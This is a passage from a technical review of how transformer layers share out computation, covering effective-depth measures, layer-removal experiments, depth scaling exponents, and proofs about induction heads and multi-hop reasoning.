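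So the model determines the kind of answer before the specific answer. This is evidence for two phases, but not yet for stages in the strict sense, because the stream would carry "positive" forward even if the remaining layers did not use the options.

### Two meanings of effective depth

Results like these led researchers to ask how much of a model's depth is "effective". *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* defines the term in three ways: as the depth where updates switch from opposing the stream to reinforcing it, where the logit lens's divergence falls below half its maximum, or where more than 30% of its top five tokens match the final ones. The table gives the results for four Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, as a share of total depth:

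| Model (layers) | Updates begin to reinforce the stream | Divergence halves | Top tokens begin to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28) | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B (28) | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B (48) | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B (64) | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The shares change little between models with 28 layers and models with 64, as we would expect if the larger models spread the same process evenly over more layers, however they do so. The shares also stay fairly constant between easy language questions and difficult competition mathematics, and between ordinary models and those trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

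These numbers don't measure wasted layers. By the last definition, nearly the whole 32-billion-parameter model is effective, and a layer that reinforces the stream may still do useful work. The measures can also be unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the divergence measure put effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on two other tests.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) uses the same name for a different quantity, based on the CKA similarity between layers. It would be 1 if all layers were identical and would equal the number of layers if they were completely unrelated. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30.

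Such a low number sounds like persistence, but the residual stream produces it even when every layer adds something new. In the ideal case, where updates are equally large and unrelated, the CKA between layers l and m is l/m for l < m. Layers 30 and 60 then score 0.5, layers 59 and 60 score 0.98, and the effective depth is

2L/(L + 1),

which is always below 2. Fifteen of the 16 models fell below this value, mostly by 20 to 44%. Further comparisons suggested that the main reason was similarity between the updates themselves.

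Layers would have similar updates if they took similar small steps or averaged several attempts at one change, but not if they wrote unrelated parts. The gap therefore slightly favours the first two readings over division, but the evidence is weak because two layers' updates can have a high CKA while pointing in unrelated directions.

### Redundancy and repair

A model could survive losing a layer that it normally uses, because another layer may hold a copy of the missing result or later layers may compensate, as in the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found. Lad and colleagues suspect that redundancy explains part of their results. The GPT-2 models were more robust than the Pythia models, perhaps because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random units and so encourages redundancy. GPT-2 layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

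Later layers can repair the gap left by a skipped layer only by changing their own updates. Csordás and colleagues found that these updates hardly changed in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, which limits how much repair can explain there. In the first half they changed a great deal, which could mean repair, damage or normal dependence on the missing layer. Researchers could distinguish these by skipping a layer while holding all later updates at their original values. If the output became worse than after an ordinary skip, the later layers had been repairing the damage, and if it became better, they had been adding to it.

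Redundancy is harder to exclude, because a backup can also hide a dependence on order. If D2 runs before D1 but can get the same result from an earlier layer, the swap will look harmless. Removing more layers should eventually remove the backups too. The sudden collapse on MMLU fits this, but it also fits the example in which 25 layers each add one point. Widespread backups would count against a strict chain of stages, since no single layer would be the only source of what the next one needs.

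### Fragile ends and fragile arithmetic

The models depend most clearly on their first layer. When Lad and colleagues deleted or moved it, the models spread their predictions over a wide range of tokens. They regard the first layer as an extension of the initial step that turns tokens into vectors, and every later layer was trained to work with its output. The first layer is therefore a stage in the full sense, but it serves the whole network and not just the next layer.

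The last layer is often fragile too. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia, though GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Gromov and colleagues advise never removing the final layer. Lad and colleagues suggest that order matters at both ends because the updates there are large. Large updates can make rearranging layers harmful even if no layer needs a specific result from another, so failures at the ends are weaker evidence for stages than they seem.

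Mathematics is the other main exception. When Sun and colleagues skipped layers, reversed them or ran them in parallel, scores on the math benchmark GSM8K were among the fastest to fall. In one example, the parallel version of Llama2-7B set up a shopping problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 50.50 instead of 49.50 for 16.50 × 3 and 142 instead of 126 for 42 × 3. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its GSM8K score.

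Arithmetic may need intermediate results such as carried digits, which would make order important. One wrong digit also spoils an answer. The length of the written solutions is probably not the main cause of this fragility, since Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model reasoned in writing before answering. Mathematics is not the only fragile task. Scores on HellaSwag, the test of text endings, declined as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed layers, although Sun and colleagues found the task relatively tolerant of reordering.

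Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, give more specific evidence that reasoning depends on the middle layers. They gave models word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained a probe to recognise the rules from layers' updates in one vocabulary, then tested it on the other. It transferred best in the middle layers. They also ranked the attention heads in Gemma 3 12B by how strongly each seemed to combine information, and removed them in groups. Removing the heads that combined the most information reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing those that mainly preserved information reduced it least.

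The same middle layers tolerate single deletions and swaps on ordinary text. Both findings can hold if the layers form a rule together, so that the group is essential but no single layer is. They could also hold if reasoning problems require chains of stages that ordinary text rarely requires. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need problems whose intermediate results they know in advance.

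## How error falls as layers are added

The experiments that removed or reordered middle layers did not rule out small steps, division or averaging. These explanations differ in how quickly a model should improve as it gets deeper. If every layer computes an independent, noisy estimate of the same change, doubling the number of layers should halve the part of the loss that depends on depth. If the layers follow a smooth path, doubling could cut it to an eighth. Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with measurements from language models and concluded that most layers are averaging.

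They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | What extra layers do | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Add more abstract levels of processing | Stages |
| Procedural assembly | Divide a smooth path into shorter steps | Small steps |
| Ensemble averaging | Add more noisy attempts at the same change | Averaging |

The first pairing is only a loose match. In compositional assembly, the extra layers do new work, while Shah and Khosla suggest that the extra layers split up work the shallow network already does. Evidence against compositional assembly therefore doesn't rule out their suggestion. The table doesn't include division or persistence.

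### Even updates through the middle layers

Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through the Pythia models and measured the angle between each token's state before and after every layer. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees. The 22 layers in between turned it much less, and for 99.6% of tokens each of them turned it by a similar angle, about 26 degrees (0.45 radians).

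If the layers built up levels of abstraction, simple tokens should stop changing at earlier layers than difficult ones. The few tokens that did stop early were mostly the first tokens of documents rather than especially simple ones. Turning by similar amounts at each layer is weaker evidence against other kinds of stages, because a layer that depends on the previous layer's result can still make an update of the same size.

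Across the Pythia family, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth. The Qwen 2.5 and OPT families gave similar results, although OPT's last few layers behaved differently from the rest. The deeper models in these families are mostly wider too, so depth may not be the only cause.

The updates also can't all point the same way, because twenty-two turns of 26 degrees in one direction would take the state round more than one and a half full circles. Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, much like the nearly right-angled steps in image classifiers. If each turn were at right angles to the direction back to the starting state, the cosine of the total angle would be the product of the cosines of the turns. That is 0.90²², or about 0.10, which would put the final state 84 degrees from where it began. Unrelated turns of this size are therefore enough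 to replace most of the state.

### Estimating the effect of depth

To measure how depth affects performance, Liu and colleagues assumed that the loss is a sum of separate terms for width w, depth d and the number of training tokens T:

loss = A/wᵃ + B/dᵇ + C/Tᶜ + E,

where E is the loss that no model could avoid. The depth exponent, b, shows how quickly the depth term shrinks. They fitted the formula to 203 results from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained to study the effects of model size and training data. They had left out the 40 results with the highest loss, most of which came from early in training.

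The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, the width exponent 0.98 ± 0.08 and the data exponent 0.30 ± 0.01. On average, the fitted losses were within 0.4% of the real ones. When the researchers replaced the depth d with d − 2, on the grounds that the first and last layers behave differently, the depth exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2.

These estimates are consistent with an exponent of 1 and far from 3, but they depend on separating the effect of depth from that of width. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew roughly as w^0.67, where w is width. A depth term with an exponent of 1.2 therefore shrinks as about w^−0.8 in these models, so it is hard to distinguish from a width term that shrinks as w^−0.98.

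As a second check, Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the same data and got an average depth exponent of 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. This result is probably less precise than it looks. The two estimates of uncertainty should be similar, but the original is 15 times as large, and the original exponent of 1.2 is more than nine of the smaller standard deviations from 1.01. The fitting algorithm may have stopped near the same value each time, whether or not it was the best fit, so the original, wider range is safer to use.

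If the width and depth terms of the loss both have an exponent of 1, the best model shape keeps width and depth in proportion as the model grows. A transformer's parameter count P is roughly proportional to w²d, so width and depth should each grow as P^(1/3), and both terms of the loss should fall as P^(−1/3). The original Chinchilla analysis found a similar exponent for model size, 0.34.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, tested shape directly by training small language models in 152 combinations of size, depth and width, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. They found that the preferred depth grew as P^0.46. Under the formula above, this would make the depth exponent only about 0.6 times the width exponent. Most Chinchilla models are much larger, so both results could be right, but equal exponents don't seem to hold at every size.

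The formula may also fail for very deep models. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), a standard transformer stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while the paper's modified transformer kept improving up to 512. All the designs compared had the same peak learning rate, which may not have suited the deepest models.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, while the architecture and data change only the coefficients, such as B. The paper says this hypothesis still needs full verification. If it is right, models whose layers do quite different things could share the same exponent.

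### Deriving the exponents

The predicted exponents follow from how the layers' errors add up. Near its minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, so a small error in the final state raises the loss in proportion to the square of that error.

When layers work by averaging, each of the d layers adds an independent error of about σ/d, so the final error is about σ/√d. The squared error is then about σ²/d, which gives a depth exponent of 1.

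For small steps, the error arises because a layer moves in a straight line while the smooth path bends. During a step of length 1/d, the path's direction changes by an amount proportional to 1/d, so the layer ends up about 1/d² away from the path. If all d errors point the same way, they add up to 1/d, and the exponent is 2. If they are independent, their total grows only as √d, which gives

√d × 1/d² = d^(−3/2),

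and an exponent of 3.

Liu and colleagues expect an exponent of 3 because they treat the errors at each step as independent. In a simple numerical method, these errors often aren't independent. For example, when the update is h itself, every step falls short of the smooth path, so the errors add up and the exponent is 2. A trained network can adjust its layers to offset such errors, which makes 3 more plausible.

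Incomplete training also changes the predicted error. In a network of d layers, if each layer has learned its step imperfectly, its error may be proportional to 1/d instead of 1/d². If these errors are independent, the final error is proportional to 1/√d.

| Case | Error per layer | Final error | Depth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, independent errors | 1/d | 1/√d | 1 |
| Small steps, incomplete training, independent errors | 1/d | 1/√d | 1 |
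| Small steps, full training, errors add up | 1/d² | 1/d | 2 |
| Small steps, full training, independent errors | 1/d² | d^(−3/2) | 3 |

An exponent near 1 can therefore come from averaging or from small steps that the network hasn't finished learning.

### Small steps as a differential equation

The formal version of small steps is the neural differential equation, which Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, introduced as a type of network with no fixed list of layers. The network gives the rate at which the state changes,

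dh/ds = f(h, s),

where s runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, and a standard numerical solver follows the resulting path. The simplest solver takes d steps of length 1/d and adds f/d to the state each time, just as a residual network with small updates does.

A residual network doesn't always approach such a path as it gets deeper, as Sander and colleagues showed with layers whose weights alternate in sign. They also proved that some networks do, assuming that the layers have no nonlinearity and start with similar weights, and that the initial loss is small. Training then keeps the weights of neighbouring layers within a constant times 1/d of each other, and the network's output approaches that of a differential equation.

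The starting weights matter because standard training starts each layer with its own random weights. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that, before training, independent random weights with updates scaled by 1/√d lead to a stochastic differential equation, whose path has random noise throughout. Weights that vary smoothly between layers, with updates scaled by 1/d, lead to an ordinary differential equation.

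Networks can behave like a smooth path if researchers design them to. Sander and colleagues trained an image classifier whose blocks shared weights within each group, then reused those weights in deeper networks that took more, shorter steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.25% in the original network and stayed above 94.5% in the deeper ones. Accuracy should hold up like this if the blocks take small steps along a smooth path, but sharing the weights made this result much more likely.

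### Students with a known teacher

Liu and colleagues studied which kinds of target lead to which exponent by training "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" with fixed random weights. Teacher and students were residual networks with a 32-coordinate stream, and their layers had a feed-forward part but no attention. The students received random inputs and learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for 128 possible outputs.

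One kind of teacher used the same weights in every layer, so its state followed a smooth path. The other had independent weights in each layer, so its state moved more like a random walk. The researchers also varied how sharply the teacher's probabilities concentrated on a few outputs.

With the irregular teachers, the students' depth exponent was close to 1 at every setting. With the smooth teachers, it rose from near 1 to about 3 during training when the target probabilities were spread out. When the probabilities were concentrated, these students learned much more slowly, and the exponent was still near 1 when training ended.

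Liu and colleagues then gave each student layer two parts, the first of which estimated the state halfway through the step. Such a layer should follow a smooth path more accurately but not help with averaging. The exponent rose to about 4 for smooth teachers, somewhat below the predicted 5, and stayed near 1 for irregular ones. This is good evidence that the two groups of students differed as the theory describes.

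The students of irregular teachers also resembled language models in that their updates were even across layers, shrank in proportion to 1/d and were nearly perpendicular to those of neighbouring layers. Liu and colleagues concluded that language models probably average too, because fully trained small steps should have an exponent of 3.

That argument assumes that language models are fully trained in the relevant sense. They may not be, since each position in a training text has only one correct next token, and the students trained more slowly on concentrated targets. The fitted formula has no term for an interaction between depth and training, so it could not show whether the depth exponent rises with more training. Researchers could test for this by fitting the exponent separately to models trained for a short time and a long time relative to their size.

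The angles between updates don't settle the question either. Students of smooth teachers had smaller angles between neighbouring updates than the other students, but the angles were still far from zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that limited training or symmetries in the network may be responsible. Large angles in Pythia are evidence against an ideal smooth path, but they don't rule out small steps, because students known to take small steps also have angles far from zero.

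### How noisy the layers would have to be

The angles do show how much noise the averaging reading requires. Suppose that each update is (f + e_j)/d, where the shared change f has length F and the errors e_j have size σ and are perpendicular to f and to one another. The cosine between any two updates is then

c = F² / (F² + σ²).

A cosine near zero means that the error in each update is much larger than the shared change. After d layers, the accumulated error relative to the shared change is

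σ / (F√d) = √((1 − c) / (cd)).

For the 22 middle layers of Pythia-410m, different cosines would give:

| Cosine between updates | Error in one update, relative to the shared change | Error left after 22 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 7.0 | 1.49 |

We can estimate the cosine in real models from measurements by Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024). In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, they studied more than 30 language models. They scaled every update to length 1, added the updates, and divided the number of layers, d, by the length of the sum. The resulting score, S, is 1 for a straight path and √d if all updates are perpendicular. It averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in the same models with random weights.

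If the updates in the untrained models are unrelated, a score of 6.54 corresponds to a depth of about 43 layers. The average cosine between updates is

c = (d/S² − 1) / (d − 1),

which is about 0.03 for a trained model of that depth. This is a rough figure, because the models differ in depth and the score includes their first and last layers. It would mean that the error in each update is about 5.4 times as large as the shared change. After 43 layers, the accumulated error would still be 83% as large as the shared change.

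Averaging would therefore leave a very inaccurate final state, unless most of the error lies in directions that hardly affect the output. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* gives some support for that possibility. It reports that a linear model with only 32 dimensions could almost perfectly reproduce how sensitive GPT-2-large's output was to changes at each layer. A small part of the state may follow a regular path while the rest varies but affects the output less. However, the linear model describes responses to added changes on particular classification tasks, not everything the layers add to the state.

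Alternatively, much of the apparent noise may be useful. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models on a relational reasoning task and found that updates aligned less with the stream on problems that required more steps. The researchers interpret this as more new computation on harder problems. Their result doesn't measure c, because they compared updates with the stream rather than with each other, but it shows why a low cosine shouldn't automatically count as error.

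### Whether division fits as well

Division explains the low cosines more easily, because updates that write different parts can be perpendicular without containing any error.

It can also produce a depth exponent of 1, but only if the benefits of successive parts shrink at a particular rate. Suppose the layers write the most important parts first, and part j reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/j². With d layers, the loss from the missing parts is proportional to the sum of 1/j² over all j greater than d, which is about 1/d. If the benefits instead fell as 1/j³, the exponent would be 2. Averaging gives an exponent of 1 without assuming any particular pattern of benefits, which is a point in its favour.

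The size of the updates also favours averaging over the simplest version of division, in which d equal, perpendicular parts add up to a change of fixed length. Each part's length would then be proportional to 1/√d, so going from 6 layers to 36 would reduce the updates to 41% of their original size. Averaging and small steps both predict a fall to 17%, which is closer to the measured 1/depth pattern. The comparison is weaker if the total change differs between shallow and deep models or if the parts overlap.

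The student experiment doesn't rule out division. A deeper student has more hidden units in total, so each of its layers could learn a different part of the teacher's overall transformation. Liu and colleagues did not delete the students' layers to see whether specific parts disappeared, or compare k layers with a single layer k times as wide. If the wide layer did just as well, the students' advantage would come from having more units rather than from running the layers in order.

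### A smooth path made of noisy steps

Small steps and averaging can occur together. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, studied residual networks that start with independent random weights, as ordinary networks do. With suitably scaled updates, such a network approaches a smooth limiting path as its depth grows. For a fixed stream width and number of training steps, the distance to the limit is at most proportional to

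1/d + 1/√(dm),

where m is the number of units in each layer. The first term comes from taking steps of finite length. The second is a sampling error, because each layer contains only a random selection of the many units that would determine the exact direction of the path. One layer's update can be a poor guide to that direction, but the errors partly cancel over many layers.

In small experiments, the measured distance was close to 0.15/d + 0.22/√(dm), where d is the number of layers and m is the number of units per layer. With 100 layers and one unit per layer, the first term is 0.0015. The second term, which comes from sampling, is 0.022 and makes up almost all of the error.

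When the stream width D can vary too, the second term, the sampling error, becomes √(D/(dm)) for networks with two-layer feed-forward blocks. Transformers usually widen their layers in proportion to the stream, so the sampling error is proportional to 1/√d. Its square is proportional to 1/d, so this theory also suggests an exponent of 1. However, Chizat's bound is on the distance from an infinitely deep network, not on the loss of a language model.

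In Liu and colleagues' version of averaging, every layer attempts the whole change, so distant layers should be as similar as neighbouring ones. If the layers instead follow a smooth path with some noise, they should become less similar with distance. Aubry and colleagues calculated how small changes to a layer's input would alter its update, then compared the directions with the largest effects. These directions aligned across layers in trained models but not untrained ones, and the alignment became strongest between neighbours. Models with more alignment also tended to score higher on benchmarks.

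The pattern fits a noisy path, or groups of similar layers, better than uniform averaging over the whole network. But it describes how layers respond to changes, so two layers with closely aligned responses could still write different updates.

### Optimal transport within one network

Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, used optimal transport to study how token states move through a single model, rather than to match layers of different networks. At each layer, the states of many tokens form a cloud of points, and the next layer moves each point. Quemy compared these moves with the plan that turns the first cloud into the second with the smallest sum of squared distances.

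Quemy used Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m and projected their states onto 16 dimensions. After removing the movement that all tokens share, he could measure the cost at four of Pythia-160m's 12 layers and five of Pythia-410m's 24. Within the precision of the method, the cost was at its minimum at all of these layers except the last layer of Pythia-160m, where it was 14 to 27% higher.

Even when the cost is low, a token's actual move may not match its move in the lowest-cost plan. The median cosine similarity between the two moves was 0.95 at the last layer of both models, but at the first layer it was only 0.58 in the smaller model and 0.66 in the larger one. In the smaller model, training raised this similarity at the last layer and lowered it at the first.

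Most middle layers moved the tokens too little to measure each layer separately, so Quemy also tested blocks of layers. From layer 4 to layer 20 of Pythia-410m, the plan that required the least movement used 96% as much movement as the model did, close to what the method gave for movements known to be optimal. This comparison uses only the positions at the start and end of the block, so it can't show whether the tokens took a smooth or a jagged route between them. The result therefore doesn't help distinguish small steps from averaging.

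Very small moves are also efficient for a trivial reason. If every token moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, it stays closer to its own starting point than to any other, so the most efficient plan sends every token where it actually went. A more sensitive measurement of the middle layers could therefore yield perfect efficiency without showing that they follow a smooth path.

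### Stages made of similar layers

Liu and colleagues did not derive their formula for the loss from first principles, and they say they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms that would produce the same exponent and similar updates. They also note that their measurements are statistical and can't show what any individual layer does.

They allow for a weaker form of compositional assembly that combines stages with averaging, as their factual-recall experiment suggests. In this form, a deeper model would have the same number of layer groups, with more layers in each group.

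We can't infer from a depth exponent of 1 how many successive groups of layers a network has. Suppose a network has g groups of equal size, each of which depends on the previous group's result. Each group has d/g layers, so averaging within it leaves a squared error of σ²g/d. If the groups' errors are independent and later groups don't amplify them, the total is σ²g²/d. This still halves when the depth doubles, so the exponent is 1 for any fixed g.

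The exponent therefore describes only the effect of adding layers, and doesn't settle whether the whole network works in stages. If Liu and colleagues are right about the groups, a shallow layer that matches several neighbouring deep layers will often match layers in the same group. Those layers would be repeated attempts at one stage, and dependence between stages would appear only at the boundaries between groups.

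## Tasks that need one result before the next

Averaging and division don't work when a network must find one result before it can look for the next. Tasks like this give the best case that layers compute in stages. The simplest is continuing a repeated pattern. Researchers have proved how much harder this is with one layer than with two.

### Induction heads

An induction head predicts that a pattern will continue as it did before. Take the letters

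b a e b c a b e b d e a.

To predict what follows the final a, the model finds the most recent earlier a, in sixth place, and copies the letter after it, b. This takes two attention layers. In the first, each position copies the previous letter into its own stream, so the b in seventh place is marked "after a". In the second, the final a attends to the latest position with that mark and copies its letter. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one attention head per layer is enough, with no feed-forward layers.

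The two layers must run in sequence because the second searches for marks that the first writes. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers also suffice when the prediction depends on the last several tokens instead of just one.

### How large a single layer would have to be

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can do this for every text of n tokens only if

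h × m × p ≥ cn,

where h is the number of attention heads, m the width, p the number of bits in each number, and c a constant. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows only as log n. Going from a thousand tokens to a million therefore makes the one-layer requirement a thousand times larger, but only doubles the number of bits that two layers need.

The proof uses a game. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must be at least k bits long, because a shorter one could not distinguish all her possible lists. Alice and Bob can turn this into an induction task by alternating his symbols with her bits. If her bits are 1, 0, 1 and he wants the second, they write

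0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The correct continuation is whatever followed the earlier question mark, which is Alice's second bit. In a one-layer transformer, each head outputs a weighted average over all positions. Alice can work out her share of that average without seeing Bob's symbols, so she needs to send only about m × p bits per head. If a small one-layer transformer could solve the task, Bob could learn any of Alice's bits from a message too short to allow this, which is impossible. The argument fails with two layers because, after the first layer, the streams at Alice's positions also depend on Bob's symbols.

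The result holds however powerful the feed-forward part is, but it describes how the layer's size must grow with text length. A layer with 32 heads that each pass on 128 numbers of 16 bits can pass on about 65,000 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a layer for texts shorter than about 130,000 tokens. Training might still fail to find a solution. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which two-layer transformers learned a version of the task and one-layer transformers had difficulty.

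### Sixteen hops in six layers

The task becomes harder if the model has to repeat the search. In the example, one hop leads from the final a to the b in seventh place. A second hop starts from that b, finds the previous b in fourth place, and returns the c after it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that a transformer can make k hops with

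⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. It doesn't need a layer for every hop because all positions work at once. When each position knows where one hop leads, the next layer can look up the answer stored at that place and so learn where two hops lead. The layer after that reaches four hops, then eight. They also prove that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k if the network is not too large, assuming a widely believed conjecture about parallel computers.

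Trained transformers behaved the same way. On sequences of 100 letters, four-layer models learned up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8 and six-layer models up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results in the theory. The sixth layer doubled the number of hops the model could make, rather than taking over part of what the five-layer model did in one layer.

A model that used this doubling would need only one more layer for four hops than for two, so the number of steps in a problem can be a poor guide to the number of layers it needs.

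### Fixed depth against logarithmic depth

In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee, in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved a related result for networks without attention. Their target functions take d inputs, each 1 or −1, and add up products of two inputs, four inputs, and so on up to all d. For four inputs, one such function is

f(x) = ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄) + (1/√2) x₁x₂x₃x₄.

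Each product is a parity, since it equals −1 when an odd number of its inputs are −1. A deep network can multiply pairs of inputs first, multiply pairs of those results in the next layer, and continue until it has all the products.

The negative half of the theorem makes three assumptions about the shallow network:

- It is fully connected, it has a fixed number of layers, L, and its width grows no faster than some power of d.
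- No weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor of d^c, where c is less than 2^(−2L−7)/L, and the vector of output weights has a length of at most 1.
- Its activation functions are smooth in a technical sense that includes tanh, the sigmoid and GELU but not ReLU, and their slopes and curvatures are also at most d^c.

For large enough d, every such network has a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4 on random inputs, for a target whose root-mean-square size is 1. The proof shows that a polynomial whose terms each multiply far fewer than √d inputs can closely approximate the network. At least a third of the target's squared size comes from products of more inputs, which the polynomial can't match.

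The positive half of the result is that a network with log₂ d + 1 layers can learn the target to any chosen accuracy, with a number of examples and a computing time that grow only polynomially in d. This network differs from ordinary ones in that each layer forms products of at most two existing features, and the training procedure adjusts one weight at a time and discards products that don't help predict the target. The procedure works because the target contains the smaller products as well as the large ones, so every intermediate result improves the prediction immediately. If the target were only the parity of all d inputs, the intermediate results would not improve the prediction in this way.

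The theorem depends heavily on its limit on the weights. The three-unit formula for the parity of three bits extends to any number of bits, with one ReLU unit per bit. A single layer of d log₂ d ReLU units, or 10,240 units for 1,024 inputs, can therefore compute Ren and colleagues' target exactly. The theorem doesn't cover this layer because ReLU is not smooth and the weights are too large. With L = 3 and a million inputs, the stretching factor would have to stay below about 1.0006. The result therefore describes what happens as d grows without limit. It shows that shallow networks with small weights fail, but it doesn't rule out every shallow network of moderate width.

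### Depth that adds a computation

The induction result is better evidence that a small one-layer transformer can't do some tasks, because it limits heads, width and precision together and holds for weights of any size. No small one-layer transformer can continue patterns in very long texts, so a two-layer transformer that does this can't be splitting a small one-layer transformer's work between its layers.

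This supports the general idea that layers can be stages, but not Shah and Khosla's suggestion that deep layers do in stages what a shallow layer does in one step. MOT would not distinguish the two cases. It would match the layer of a one-layer transformer with both layers of a two-layer one, with half its mass on each, even if only the two-layer transformer could continue the pattern.

Depth splits one layer's computation into steps only if a single layer of reasonable size can do the whole task and the deeper network does it through an intermediate result. Three-bit parity meets this condition. The theorems also don't show that the extra layers of a 28-layer language model add new stages to those of a 16-layer one, since both have far more than the two layers an induction head needs.

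### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Questions that combine two facts are a more natural test. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

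To find out, they trained 30 million features to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin".

They checked the result in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the opposite. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

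This comes close to the most specific test for stages. The answer is a different word from "California", so the stream can't just carry "California" to the output, as it carries a replaced total in the adding network. Later layers probably used "California" to find the capital, unless the California features already contained information about Sacramento.

The experiment shows that a language model can work in stages, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even in this example, the model had a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so its answer didn't depend entirely on stages.

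The Space Needle experiment by Liu and colleagues gives less specific evidence. They corrupted the vectors for "The Space Needle" in Pythia-12b so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time from a normal run and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. The states that helped most were in two groups of layers, an earlier one that seems to retrieve the fact and a later one that seems to extract the answer.

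Restoring a state shows that it contains enough information to help, but not which later layer uses it. Within each group, recovery varied irregularly from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that many layers hold the same knowledge, and they use it to justify averaging within each group.

### More hops without more depth

If models generally worked in stages, harder problems should make more use of their later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

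d = Σ l e_l / Σ e_l,

where l is a layer's number and e_l is its influence on later layers when they skip it, measured only at later positions in the text. They used MATH, a set of mathematics problems with graded difficulty, and MQuAKE, a set of questions that each combine several facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty in MATH or with the number of hops in MQuAKE.

They also tested an arithmetic problem and a two-hop question by replacing one token's state at one layer at a time with an average state. In the arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed every token until about the middle of the network, whether the token belonged to an early or a late step. If the model had computed the steps one after another, it should have needed the numbers for the last step until later layers than the numbers for earlier steps.

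However, the depth score could miss short chains. Each level had only 20 examples, and the score is an average over all layers. If the first 40 layers of a model mattered equally and the rest not at all, the score would be 20.5, and using one more layer would raise it only to 21. Measuring only later positions also leaves out any hop that the model completes at the position where it gives the answer. The MATH levels are a loose measure of depth, since a problem can be difficult without requiring a long chain of results.

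*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* used a more controlled task. Short stories, 100 for each length, described a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, and the model had to answer with a single token naming the relation between two people. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Most smaller models showed no difference, but they performed poorly on the task. A second test, which replaced hidden states, showed that models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain was longer.

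The paper describes this as limited evidence, which only partly contradicts Csordás and colleagues. The effects became clearer after fine-tuning on the task, especially when the training included nothing to preserve the model's general language ability. Ordinary pretraining may therefore do little to produce this arrangement of layers, even if models can learn it.

Csordás and colleagues found similar evidence in small models they trained from scratch on mathematics. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a design in which layers share weights. In the examples they examined, all the models used more of their depth for later steps. The effect was clearest in MoEUT models trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly did not produce this effect. This evidence comes from only four examples, but it suggests that both the training data and the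 architecture influence whether a transformer works in stages.

### When the answer appears before the intermediate result

MQuAKE may also be a poor test because models can guess some answers without working through every hop. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) looked for the intermediate facts, or bridges, in questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They copied a hidden state into a separate prompt and checked whether the model then named the bridge or the answer.

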